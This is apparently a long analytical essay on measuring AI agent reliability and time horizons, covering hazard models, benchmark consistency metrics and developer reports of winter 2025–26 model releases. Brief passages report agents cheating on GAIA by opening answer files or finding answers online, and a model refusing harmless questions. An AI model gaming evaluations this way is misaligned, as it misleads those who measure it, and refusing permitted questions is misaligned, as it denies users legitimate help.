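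GPT-5's published horizons provide a rough one. Its 50% horizon was 137 minutes, so a constant hazard implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, and METR's figure was 25. One agent could be an accident, but METR's first paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A half-life would make them 3.1 times shorter. Agents seem to fail more often on short tasks than a half-life allows, and less often on long ones. (The test is not quite fair to Ord, since METR reads its 80% horizons off a logistic curve and that curve has a shape of its own.)

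### A hazard that seems to fall

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last, has a standard curve for a hazard that changes over time. It is the Weibull curve, which in terms of the 50% horizon is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1 this is Ord's half-life. When k is below 1 the hazard falls as the task goes on, and when k is above 1 it rises, as it does for a machine that wears out. (This k has nothing to do with the number of attempts in pass^k.)

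In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data, and the result changed Ord's mind. Ord explained why that February in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The shape parameter k was significantly below 1 for every model, which means the hazard falls as a task goes on. A better fit alone would have been weak evidence, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as one without it. The values of k clustered around 0.6 and had changed little over the years. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout the task, but it declined in much the same way as it did for older models.

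For people attempting METR's tasks, k was about 0.37. If a person with that k and an agent with a k of 0.6 both had a 50% horizon of two hours, the person would finish 22% of sixteen-hour tasks and the agent 9%. The agent would finish 88% of tasks that take seven and a half minutes, and the person 78%.

GPT-5 shows how much depends on the choice of curve. A Weibull curve with a k of 0.67 passes through both of its published horizons, as METR's logistic curve does. The predictions of the three curves are:

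| Curve | Success on 15-minute tasks | 80% horizon | Success on 8-hour tasks | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 93% | 44 min | 9% | 2 min |
| METR's logistic | 86% | 25 min | 26% | 29 s |
| Weibull, k = 0.67 | 85% | 25 min | 20% | 14 s |

The logistic and Weibull curves nearly agree where METR has plenty of tasks, but diverge at the extremes. In an example from Ord, the Weibull 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one. Hamilton found that the logistic curve fitted slightly better overall, while Ord leans towards the Weibull because its mechanism is more plausible to him, and regards all 99% horizons as deeply uncertain. His caution is sensible for a team that needs an agent to be right 99 times in 100, because the published data aren't enough to tell whether the agent would be limited to tasks of minutes or seconds.

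### A mixture of easy and hard tasks

METR compares tasks of different lengths, which can also differ in difficulty. It doesn't record when an agent fails within a task, although both readings treat the curve as a record of what happens during one. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* instead treats human time purely as a rating of difficulty, like a chess player's rating. An agent with a score of h succeeds at a task with a score of t with probability h/(h + t). This is METR's curve with a steepness of 1, and it involves no steps or hazard.

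Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, calculated how much a mixture of tasks can make a constant hazard appear to fall. An imaginary agent has a constant hazard on every task, but at every length half of the tasks are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of eight hours. It completes 58% of one-hour tasks, 45% of two-hour tasks, 36% of four-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. A single half-life that gave 58% at one hour would give 34% at two hours, 12% at four and about 1% at eight. The agent's hazard appears to fall as it works because it fails almost all the long hard tasks, so the remaining successes come from the easy ones.

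Zhao, a student at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, proves that a mix of easier and harder tasks, each with a constant hazard, can produce any logistic horizon curve with a steepness of 1 or less. A curve meets this condition if its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, and GPT-5's is 18%. The hazard within each task could even be rising. If a Weibull fit across tasks gives a k of 0.6, the k within tasks could be 0.6 or higher, given Zhao's assumption that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length. When Zhao simulated tasks of mixed difficulty with a constant hazard, a Weibull fit returned a k of 0.53.

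Researchers who study human mortality have long made this argument, and Ord had raised it in a footnote in 2025. It also weakens the comparison with people, because METR's human results combine people of different ability. A mixture of strong and weak participants would produce the same slow decline even if each person had a constant hazard.

METR's tasks almost certainly differ in difficulty for agents. If GPT-5 had an even chance on every task near its horizon, six runs of the same task would all end the same way only about 3% of the time. In METR's runs, this happened on about two thirds of those tasks. Nguyen and Fithian saw similar agreement across 26 AI models. They treat repeated runs of one agent on one task as partly redundant and give them less weight in their main statistical model.

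### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations because each run faces exactly the same task. Suppose the hazard within every task is constant and an agent has a half-life of g on a task of length t. It succeeds once with probability 2^(−t/g) and twice in a row with probability 2^(−2t/g), which is also its chance of completing a task of the same kind that is twice as long. After averaging over easy and hard tasks, the chance of two successes still equals the chance of one success at twice the length, as long as the mixture is the same at every length. In the imaginary example, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 45% of the time, which is also the success rate of a single run at two hours.

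A tester can plot the chance that two runs both succeed (pass^2) against task length and measure how far that curve lies from the single-run curve. If the hazard is constant, pass^2 at any length equals single-run success at twice that length. More generally, the factor is 2^(1/k), where k is below 1 if the hazard falls during a task and above 1 if it rises. The factor is 4 when k is 0.5 and about 1.4 when k is 2.

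Zhao applied this to METR's public data and found no sign of a falling hazard. For GPT-5, the estimate of k was about 3.7 on the original task suite and 2.2 on the revised one. Among the models Zhao counted as leading, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, the 95% interval for k was entirely above 1 for all five in the original data and nine of ten in the revised data. An analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, is consistent with this. It found that the ordinary horizon is about 2.4 times as long as the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four runs. Under a constant hazard, it would be four times as long.

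This apparent reversal of Hamilton's result depends on the runs being independent, because a shared technical fault that spoiled several runs at once would also make them agree. It assumes, too, that the mix of easy and hard tasks does not change with length. The estimates are also sensitive to the human times. When Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had actually timed people, the interval no longer lay entirely above 1 for any of the ten leading models in the revised data.

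### The same steps inside a longer task

Treating success rates at different task lengths as a history of what happens within a task also assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao doubts this assumption. It can't be tested in general with METR's data, because each task has only one length and METR scores only the end result. If long tasks are harder from the beginning, success drops more steeply with length, just as it would if the hazard rose during the task.

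Zhao tested the assumption on a task where a program can check every step. The model receives a starting number and two lists, and at each step it multiplies the previous result by an entry from one list and adds an entry from the other. A task of 24 steps is exactly the first half of a task of 48, so any difference in accuracy on those 24 steps must come from what surrounds them. Zhao ran four experiments, each with 100 new chains and eight runs of every chain at each length, and wrote down the main analyses in advance. (The plans are in Zhao's own dated files and not in an outside registry.)

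In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model that reasons before it answers, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there. When the task continued to step 48, it got those same steps right in 573 runs, a drop of 15.5 percentage points. In the second experiment, the drop was 14.0 points with one setting for the randomness of the model's output and 12.8 with another. In the third, it was 9.5 points. The fourth experiment used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on chains of 48 and 96 steps, and accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower in the longer chains.

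Making the task longer increased Qwen3-8B's failures mostly in the steps just before the short task would have ended. In the second experiment, at the model's recommended settings, 1.8% of the runs that were correct through step 18 failed on steps 19 to 24 when the task had 24 steps, compared with 13.4% when it had 48.

Longer lists in the prompt caused more of the drop than the request for more steps did. A longer chain needs both, so Zhao varied them separately in the third experiment. Longer lists lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 11.5 points, while asking for more steps from lists of the same length lowered it by 1.3, too little to distinguish from zero. These two effects add up to more than the total drop because an added sentence in some prompts seemed to help slightly. The longer lists added only 144 tokens, or word fragments, of input. For gpt-oss-20b, the lists explained about half of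 the drop and the request for more steps explained much of the rest.

These models also failed at a higher rate in the second half of a long chain than in the first. If the hazard had never risen, a model's chance of getting through 48 steps would be at least the square of its chance of getting through 24. In the first experiment, it averaged about 50 percentage points below that square. This comparison uses two points in the same runs, so it doesn't depend on the assumption about shared beginnings. It shows that the hazard rose on some chains, but not necessarily on all.

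These results are weak evidence about Claude Code or Copilot, because Zhao tested two small models on one kind of arithmetic, without tools or outside feedback. Nobody has measured in this way whether software tasks that take people longer also burden an agent more from the start, for example with more code to read. But the experiments do show that the assumption can fail, so we cannot determine from METR's data alone whether an agent's hazard rises or falls.

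### Splitting the work

Whether it helps to split a long task across sessions depends on how the hazard changes during the task. Suppose an agent completes half of all two-hour tasks, and a developer cuts one into four half-hour pieces and gives each to a fresh session. If the hazard is constant, splitting makes no difference, because each piece succeeds 84% of the time and all four succeed 50% of the time. If the hazard falls within a task and k is 0.6, each new session starts again where failure is most likely, so each piece succeeds 74% of the time and all four only 30%. If the hazard rises and k is 2, each piece succeeds 96% of the time and all four 84%.

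All three agents have the same 50% horizon, and a suitable mixture of tasks could give them the same horizon curve. So the curve doesn't justify splitting work into smaller tasks, or leaving a session running because it has gone well so far.

Some direct evidence supports splitting long tasks. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate returned to roughly that of a short chain. Sinha and colleagues also found that removing the earlier conversation reduced self-conditioning in models that don't reason before answering. But Zhao supplied the correct value at step 24, whereas a developer halfway through a software change rarely has a state known to be correct. A new session may also lack information about the code that the agent found in the old one.

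### Adding checkpoints and trying again

A checkpoint is a point where somebody tests the work so far and saves a state to return to. Its value comes from the test. With a constant hazard and a perfect test after each half-hour piece, an agent that may retry each piece once completes the two-hour task 90% of the time. If the only test comes at the end and the agent may retry the whole task once, it succeeds 75% of the time. Checkpoints also save work, because after a failure the agent repeats a half-hour piece instead of the whole task. On average it does about 2.3 hours' worth of work with checkpoints and 3 hours' worth without them.

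Those calculations assume that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. METR's figures for GPT-5 make this doubtful. Suppose that it always completes a third of the tasks near its horizon, never completes another third, and has an even chance on the rest. One retry then raises its success rate from 50% to 58%, rather than to the 75% that the assumption implies. After a failure, an identical second attempt has only a one in six chance of success, because most failures are on tasks that GPT-5 never completes. A developer would often do better to change the instructions, give the agent something it lacked or take over the task. This is the best-supported practical conclusion here because it doesn't depend on a theory of what happens inside a run.

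Another reason not to rely on going back and trying again is that the agents may repeat the same mistake. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, long before the failure was visible. Restoring the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. Restoring an agent also doesn't undo its actions elsewhere, so the agent may repeat a payment it has already made.

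The early errors aren't enough to establish a falling hazard, because Wang and colleagues looked only at runs that failed, and estimating a hazard also requires the runs that got past the same point safely. They also found that in 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the end, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A saved state is of little use if nobody notices the need to go back to it, so a separate reviewer who looks for such contradictions may be more useful than frequent saves.

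To find out how the hazard changes during real work, testers would have to check runs at intermediate points. Zhao recommends that benchmarks record whether each run is still correct at a few preset points, and that they include tasks that begin the same way but differ in length. For software, that could mean writing a short and a long version of one feature request, with hidden tests for the part both versions share.

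## Princeton's reliability tests: whether agents can repeat their successes

An agent that fixes a bug once may not fix it again on another run, or after a small change in the wording of the request. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University set out to measure this reliability separately from the success rate. They defined four dimensions of reliability, based on how engineers treat it in aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. Consistency is how similar repeated runs of a task are. Robustness is how well an agent keeps succeeding when the wording or the environment changes. Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how rarely it breaks rules, and how little harm follows when it does.

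The final version of their paper, which appeared at the 2026 ICML conference, covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model attempted each task five times on two benchmarks. GAIA's open-ended questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and the researchers used 165 of them. τ-bench, the customer-service test, is more structured because the agent can use only a fixed set of tools on a simulated database. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Neither benchmark consists of software work, so the results apply to coding agents only indirectly.

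### Scoring repeated runs

The main part of consistency is whether the outcome repeats. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, it scores

(2p − 1)²

for that task, and the scores are then averaged over all tasks. Five successes or five failures score 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.36, and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent by this measure.

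These scores are easier to interpret as the chance that two runs of the same task end differently. With five runs per task, that chance is 0.625 × (1 − score). On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public dashboard, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, so two runs end differently 28% of the time for the least consistent agent and 8% for the most consistent. The chance may be higher in everyday use, because the researchers set the models' randomness to zero where they could.

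An earlier version of the paper used a faulty formula that gave every task with mixed results a score of zero, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. The final version corrects this. The team also closed off three ways for agents to cheat on GAIA: opening a file that contained the answer, seeing the benchmark's name in file paths, and finding copies of the answers online.

Consistency has two other parts, which count as much as the outcome. One compares how often the agent takes each type of action, and in what order, between runs. The other compares the resources it uses, such as time and tokens. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but vary the order, and their resource use varied a good deal, especially on GAIA. A developer who cares only about the finished code could reasonably ignore the order of actions, and Rabanser and colleagues allow for leaving it out.

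### Rewording requests and breaking tools

Robustness is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the ordinary success rate, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The researchers tested three kinds of change: five rewordings of each task, with the typos and abbreviations of hurried users; new field names and date formats in the data; and simulated faults such as timeouts.

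Most agents scored close to 1 on the fault and format tests. The fault test was rather mild, though. It triggered a fault on 20% of calls, but the published pseudocode retries each one up to three times, with rising odds of recovery, so only about 2% of calls fail permanently. Rewording the requests separated the agents more clearly, with dashboard scores from 0.76 to 0.96. Several models lost much more accuracy from rewording on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that misreading a request on GAIA can lead an agent to run a different web search, while τ-bench leaves it few ways to go wrong.

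For safety, a language model reads the record of each run and looks for violations, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check. The score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. If 4% of tasks had violations with an average severity of 0.5, the score would be 0.98. Recent models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score, which is the plain average of the other three dimensions, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

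### Calibration and discrimination

After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. They used the ratings to measure two separate things.

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The researchers group answers by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its success rate, and subtract the average gap from 1. An agent scores 1 if the two match at every confidence level, so that, for example, it is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence.

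Discrimination measures whether an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. It is 1 if every success received higher confidence than every failure, and about 0.5 if confidence carries no information about success.

Suppose an agent makes a hundred code changes, of which 75 are right, and reports 75% confidence in each. Its calibration is perfect, but its discrimination is no better than chance. The developer knows that about 25 changes are wrong but not which ones, so finding them all means checking all hundred. If the agent's discrimination were perfect, the developer could check the 25 changes with the lowest confidence and merge the rest.

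The best discrimination score on the dashboard is 0.75, from an agent with an accuracy of about 75%. If its confidence in successes and in failures followed two bell curves of equal width, a developer would have to check about 70 of every 100 changes to catch 90% of the faulty ones. With no discrimination, the developer would have to check 90. One of the most accurate agents, at 80%, had a discrimination score of only 0.54, so its confidence would save hardly any checking.

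Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. These results concern only what agents report about themselves. A software team can also run tests or have a second model review the code, but Rabanser and colleagues did not measure how well those methods identify failures.

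### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Over about two years of releases, accuracy climbed steadily while overall reliability rose only a little. The gains in reliability were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The dashboard's scores, averaged over both benchmarks, show where the most accurate agents are ahead:

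| Measure | Five least accurate agents | Five most accurate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Consistency | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Predictability | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Discrimination (not in the overall score) | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an accuracy of 62.8% and a consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark, and 79.5% and 0.84 on the other. The lower scores are probably from GAIA, since agents were generally less consistent on it.

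In late November 2026, the newest model on the Princeton dashboard was still Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May, so the results don't cover GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or anything else from the second half of the year.

### Is this accuracy under another name?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs a separate measure because two agents with the same accuracy may still differ in how they fail. One may fail on the same tasks every time, while the other fails unpredictably. They accept that an agent that always succeeds is also consistent, robust and easy to predict, but point out that current agents are far from perfect.

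The reliability scores could reflect accuracy. Across the 15 agents on the dashboard, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Ranking the agents by accuracy alone would give nearly the same order as ranking them by reliability.

Some of the measures adjust for accuracy. Robustness divides by the agent's ordinary success rate, so a weak agent can score as well as a strong one. Discrimination compares successes with failures and doesn't depend on how many there are of each. The cost comparison uses only successful runs. Outcome consistency treats steady failure like steady success, which removes much of its link to accuracy. But an agent with 95% accuracy can't score below 0.81 on it, because it fails too rarely for its results to vary much.

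Predictability has no such adjustment. Its score is 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result, with a success counting as 1 and a failure as 0. An agent that reports 90% confidence after every task would score 0.45 at 33% accuracy and 0.81 at 77%, although it would be no better at judging its own work. Its calibration score would also rise, from 0.43 to 0.87. Some of the observed improvement in calibration may have occurred because overconfident agents became accurate enough to justify their confidence.

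Predictability accounts for about 70% of the difference in overall reliability between the two groups in the table. Without it, the average of consistency and robustness correlates with accuracy at only about 0.55.

The main result still holds, but in a narrower form. The influence of accuracy inflates the reliability scores of the most accurate agents, so removing it would make their lead even smaller. Accuracy more than doubles from the least accurate group to the most accurate, while consistency rises by 0.05 and discrimination by 0.07. The small rise in robustness is weaker evidence of a problem, since even the least accurate agents average 0.90 and have little room to improve. The sizes of the gains are also not strictly comparable, because accuracy and reliability are measured in different units.

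### The same models on longer tasks

Most tasks in the Princeton tests are fairly short. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) varied task length in *Beyond pass@1*. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them into four groups by how long they should take a person. Ten open-weight models (models anyone can download) attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, producing 23,392 completed runs.

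With the simpler scaffold, the average success rate on a single try was 76.3% for tasks of up to 5 minutes, 59.8% for 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% for 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52.1% for longer tasks. Software had the largest decline. On a score that gives credit for partly finished work, it fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Much of the difference is probably because some document tasks that take a person most of an hour need only four to eight tool calls from an agent.

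Results on short tasks were a poor guide to which model to use for long ones. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the shortest tasks and 34.3% of the longest, while Llama 3.3 70B completed 74.7% and 54.5%. GLM-4.5 Air came first on the shortest tasks and fourth on the longest. The second scaffold, which let agents keep notes, made six of the ten models worse on long tasks and clearly helped none. Khanal and colleagues think the notes used up steps and space in the prompt.

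Two of their broader claims are less secure. One is that success falls faster than a constant failure rate would predict. Their example is Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 22.2% of tasks in the third group. A constant failure rate would predict 33% if those tasks were four times as long as the shortest ones. But measured by human time, they are at least six times as long, and a factor of six lowers the prediction to 19%, slightly below the observed rate.

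They also report that for the four strongest models, results varied more than twice as much on long tasks as on short ones, and they treat this as a sign of capability. For pass-or-fail results, the variance is roughly p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and it is highest when p is 50%. GLM-4.5 Air's success rate fell from 90.7% on the two shorter groups of tasks to 72.7% on the two longer ones. That drop alone would increase the variance 2.35-fold, and the measured increase was 2.37-fold. The sceptic is right here that the reliability measure is mostly the success rate in another form.

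The study is better evidence about the effect of task length than about whether agents can repeat their successes, because its results by length are mainly single-try success rates and partial credit. Each run also had limits on the number of steps and the amount of text it could process, which may have caused some of the failures on long tasks.

### Sixteen right answers in a row

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested much newer models on much easier questions. They wrote 136 families of four closely related questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Eighteen models answered each question six times, without tools. The tests covered models, not agents, but an agent that miscounts or misreads something early in a task may carry the mistake through to the end.

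The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Kelly and colleagues also calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times over, which takes sixteen correct answers. For the same five models, that chance ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 86%. Small differences in single-try accuracy became large differences on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on whole families, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

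If every answer had the same independent chance of being right, a model with 97% accuracy would get sixteen right in a row only 61% of the time. The best models did far better because their mistakes were concentrated on a few questions. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions with mixed results. For GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly all the remaining failures came from questions it got wrong every time. It was right on 97.8% of single tries and had a 97.5% chance of answering the same question correctly four times in a row.

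Most of these fixed failures would be hard to recognise in advance. Among the twelve best models, 61% to 85% of the question families with any mistake had mistakes on only one of the four versions. A model could answer three versions correctly every time and fail on the fourth. Different models also tended to fail on the same version (in one family, 15 of the 18 did), so using a second model to check the first would miss some of these errors.

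The results look better for text-only work. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers, and on text-only families the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% for sixteen correct answers. Extra reasoning also helped far more with text. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

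Kelly and colleagues kept only questions on which at least one of a panel of earlier models had made a mistake, so the 86% should not be read as a failure rate for everyday questions. Human testers, working alone with pen and paper, answered the original question in each family once, rather than sixteen times, and got 90.8% right, which is below the best models' score.

Reliability on this test can improve quickly. Between versions 5.1 and 5.2 of Anthropic's Claude Fable, the score for sixteen correct answers rose from 49.7% to 73.7%, while single-try accuracy rose from 85.7% to 93.4%. Unlike the Princeton consistency score, this measure doesn't adjust for accuracy, and much of the rise comes from making fewer mistakes. The improvement still helps someone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

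## The model releases of winter 2025–26 and why progress felt sudden

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a programmer who had led AI work at Tesla, called AI agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade of work. In December he tried the newest agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in July 2026, Wiblin describes tens of thousands of programmers reaching a similar view in December 2025. Yet the new models scored only a few points higher than their predecessors on the best-known coding benchmarks.

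### Four releases in ten weeks

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the model scored 4.3 percentage points higher than Sonnet 4.5, released two months earlier, on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in Python projects. Opus 4.5 also used 48% fewer tokens. It beat every human candidate on a two-hour exam that Anthropic sets for engineers, but it had the advantage of making several attempts in parallel and choosing among them.

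GPT-5.2 followed on 11 December. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), it scored 80.0% on SWE-bench Verified, against 76.3% for GPT-5.1. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test in four programming languages, the score rose from 50.8% to 55.6%.

Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models on 5 February 2026. In its launch message, reproduced in The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic introduces the Claude Opus 4.6 model* (2026), Anthropic promised that Opus 4.6 would plan more carefully, work for longer and catch more of its own mistakes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) lists a SWE-Bench Pro score of 56.8%, barely above GPT-5.2-Codex's 56.4%. But scores rose from 64.0% to 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a command line, and from 38.2% to 64.7% on a test of operating a desktop computer.

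### What developers reported

One of the earliest dated accounts is Simon Willison's *GPT-5.2* (2025). Willison, a programmer and blogger, reported on 14 December that GPT-5.2 had converted a complex Python library to JavaScript in Codex CLI, working for nearly four hours without intervention and following the specification exactly.

In January Karpathy judged that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. On 26 February Willison (2026) quoted a stronger claim from him, that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since", though Karpathy attached "a number of asterisks". His example, in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, was a video analysis dashboard that an agent built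 in 30 minutes from a request in plain English. He thought it would have taken a whole weekend three months earlier.

*An AI Odyssey, Part 4* gives a less dramatic account, describing one improvement in the summer of 2025 and another in December and January. The developer who wrote it roughly estimates that agents helped with 20% of the coding effort in August and about 60% after the winter, and they still sometimes needed direction. Many researchers and engineers at OpenAI described their jobs in February as fundamentally different from two months before, though this comes from the company's own launch announcement.

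People who notice no change seldom write about it, so these accounts can't establish how common the experience was. Records of behaviour are slightly better evidence. In March, Willison described the coding record of Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, whose 1,658 contributions in a year were sparse from June to November and increased markedly from December. Wiblin notes that the price of renting Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, rose by half between December and July, although computing power has usually become about 30% cheaper each year. Both records show that people used AI more, but not how much of the increase came from better models.

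### METR's estimates for the new models

METR's time horizon estimates seemed to confirm a jump. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about five hours for Opus 4.5 and just under six for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. AIgazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record* then reported an estimate of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from six hours to nearly 98.

On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, which lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 to about 12 hours and the interval to 5.3–66 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the software penalised steep curves when it should simply have chosen the curve that made the recorded passes and fails most likely. As a result, every curve came out slightly too flat. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong model's horizon, and a flatter curve through those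 results takes longer to fall to 50%. The correction therefore reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less.

Even an increase from five hours to 12 in 73 days looks like a leap. If the horizon had doubled every 131 days, as METR estimated in January for models since 2023, it would have reached about 7.4 hours, which is well inside the interval for Opus 4.6. METR also reported an interval for Opus 4.5 that extended to more than 11 hours, 2.3 times its estimate. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a post on LessWrong, argues that estimates with intervals this wide can show a trend over several years but not over a few months.

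The estimate for Opus 4.6 also depended heavily on a few tasks. METR keeps most of its tasks private, and when it left out the public ones, the horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The same change moved the horizons of most other models by 5 to 10%. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks in which the agent tries to optimise something. On four of these, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its runs, and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 does well on other optimisation problems too. The improvement on those tasks was probably real, but it was much larger than on the rest of the suite.

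The fitting method can give a better model a shorter 50% horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Fewer failures on easy tasks allow a steeper curve, which crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. METR also tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve, and the reasonable ones gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5.

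METR's estimates are compatible with both a jump in February and a continuation of the previous two years' trend. They do little to explain why so many people changed their minds in December, because they show the models responsible, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, only modestly ahead of earlier ones.

### Cotra's forecast and its revision

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she set her median higher, at 24 hours, because progress might have accelerated. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was around 40.

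Seven weeks later Cotra considered her forecast much too low. She gave more weight to results on individual tasks than to the 12-hour estimate. METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four of them reliably. Agents had also written a C compiler and converted a large game to another language, jobs that would have taken a person weeks or months, though their specifications were unusually precise. With ten months of progress still to come, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half the time at 24-hour tasks. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

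On METR's newer suite, the best models had a time horizon of about a working week in November. That is well above her January median and close to her 80th percentile, but less than half of her March guess. The comparison is rough because the suites contain different tasks, but it suggests that the January forecast was too low and the March revision may have been too high.

Cotra also doubts that the time horizon means much beyond a few weeks of work. Several people can't usefully split the work of debugging one failing test, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project is easier to divide, and most projects that take years consist of smaller pieces. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might plan a large project while others carried out the pieces, and the project's total length might hardly matter. Cotra expects this to work for a surprising number of projects but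 probably not all. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months.

### When handing over a task starts to pay

According to Wiblin, progress felt sudden in December because agents' errors at each step became rare enough that delegating a well-specified task was finally faster than doing it oneself. The success rate above which delegating saves time is called the break-even success rate.

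Suppose that a task takes a developer 60 minutes by hand. Writing the request for an agent and checking the result take 45 minutes together. If the agent fails, the developer notices and does the whole task by hand, so the total is 105 minutes. With a success rate of p, the average time with the agent is 45 + 60(1 − p) minutes, and the average saving is

60 − 45 − 60(1 − p) = 15 − 60(1 − p)

At a 70% success rate, the developer loses 3 minutes per task on average. At 80%, the developer gains 3. The two cancel at 75%, the break-even success rate. More generally, if the task takes H minutes by hand and the request and check take c minutes, the saving is pH − c, and the break-even rate is

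p* = c / H

The average time saved rises in a straight line as the agent improves, and a gain of 6 minutes on an hour's work is hard to notice. But a developer who wants to save time should hand over none of these tasks at 70% reliability and all of them at 80%.

Faster checking lowers the break-even rate. If the request takes 10 of the 45 minutes and the check takes 35, good automatic tests that cut the check to 20 minutes lower the rate from 75% to 50%. Cutting the check to 5 minutes lowers it to 25%. An agent that wastes one developer's time can therefore save time on the same task for another developer who has better tests.

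The break-even rate also depends on how long a failure takes to fix. If the developer can repair a failed attempt in 30 minutes instead of starting again, the rate is 50%. If the developer needs 90 minutes to clean up after the agent and do the task, it is 83%. These figures assume that the check catches every failure. A fault that gets through may take far more than an hour to deal with later, which makes the true break-even rate higher.

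METR's estimates give a rough idea of where the winter models stood. For simplicity, the calculation below uses the steepness of GPT-5's published curve for all three models.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted success on one-hour tasks | Average saving in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
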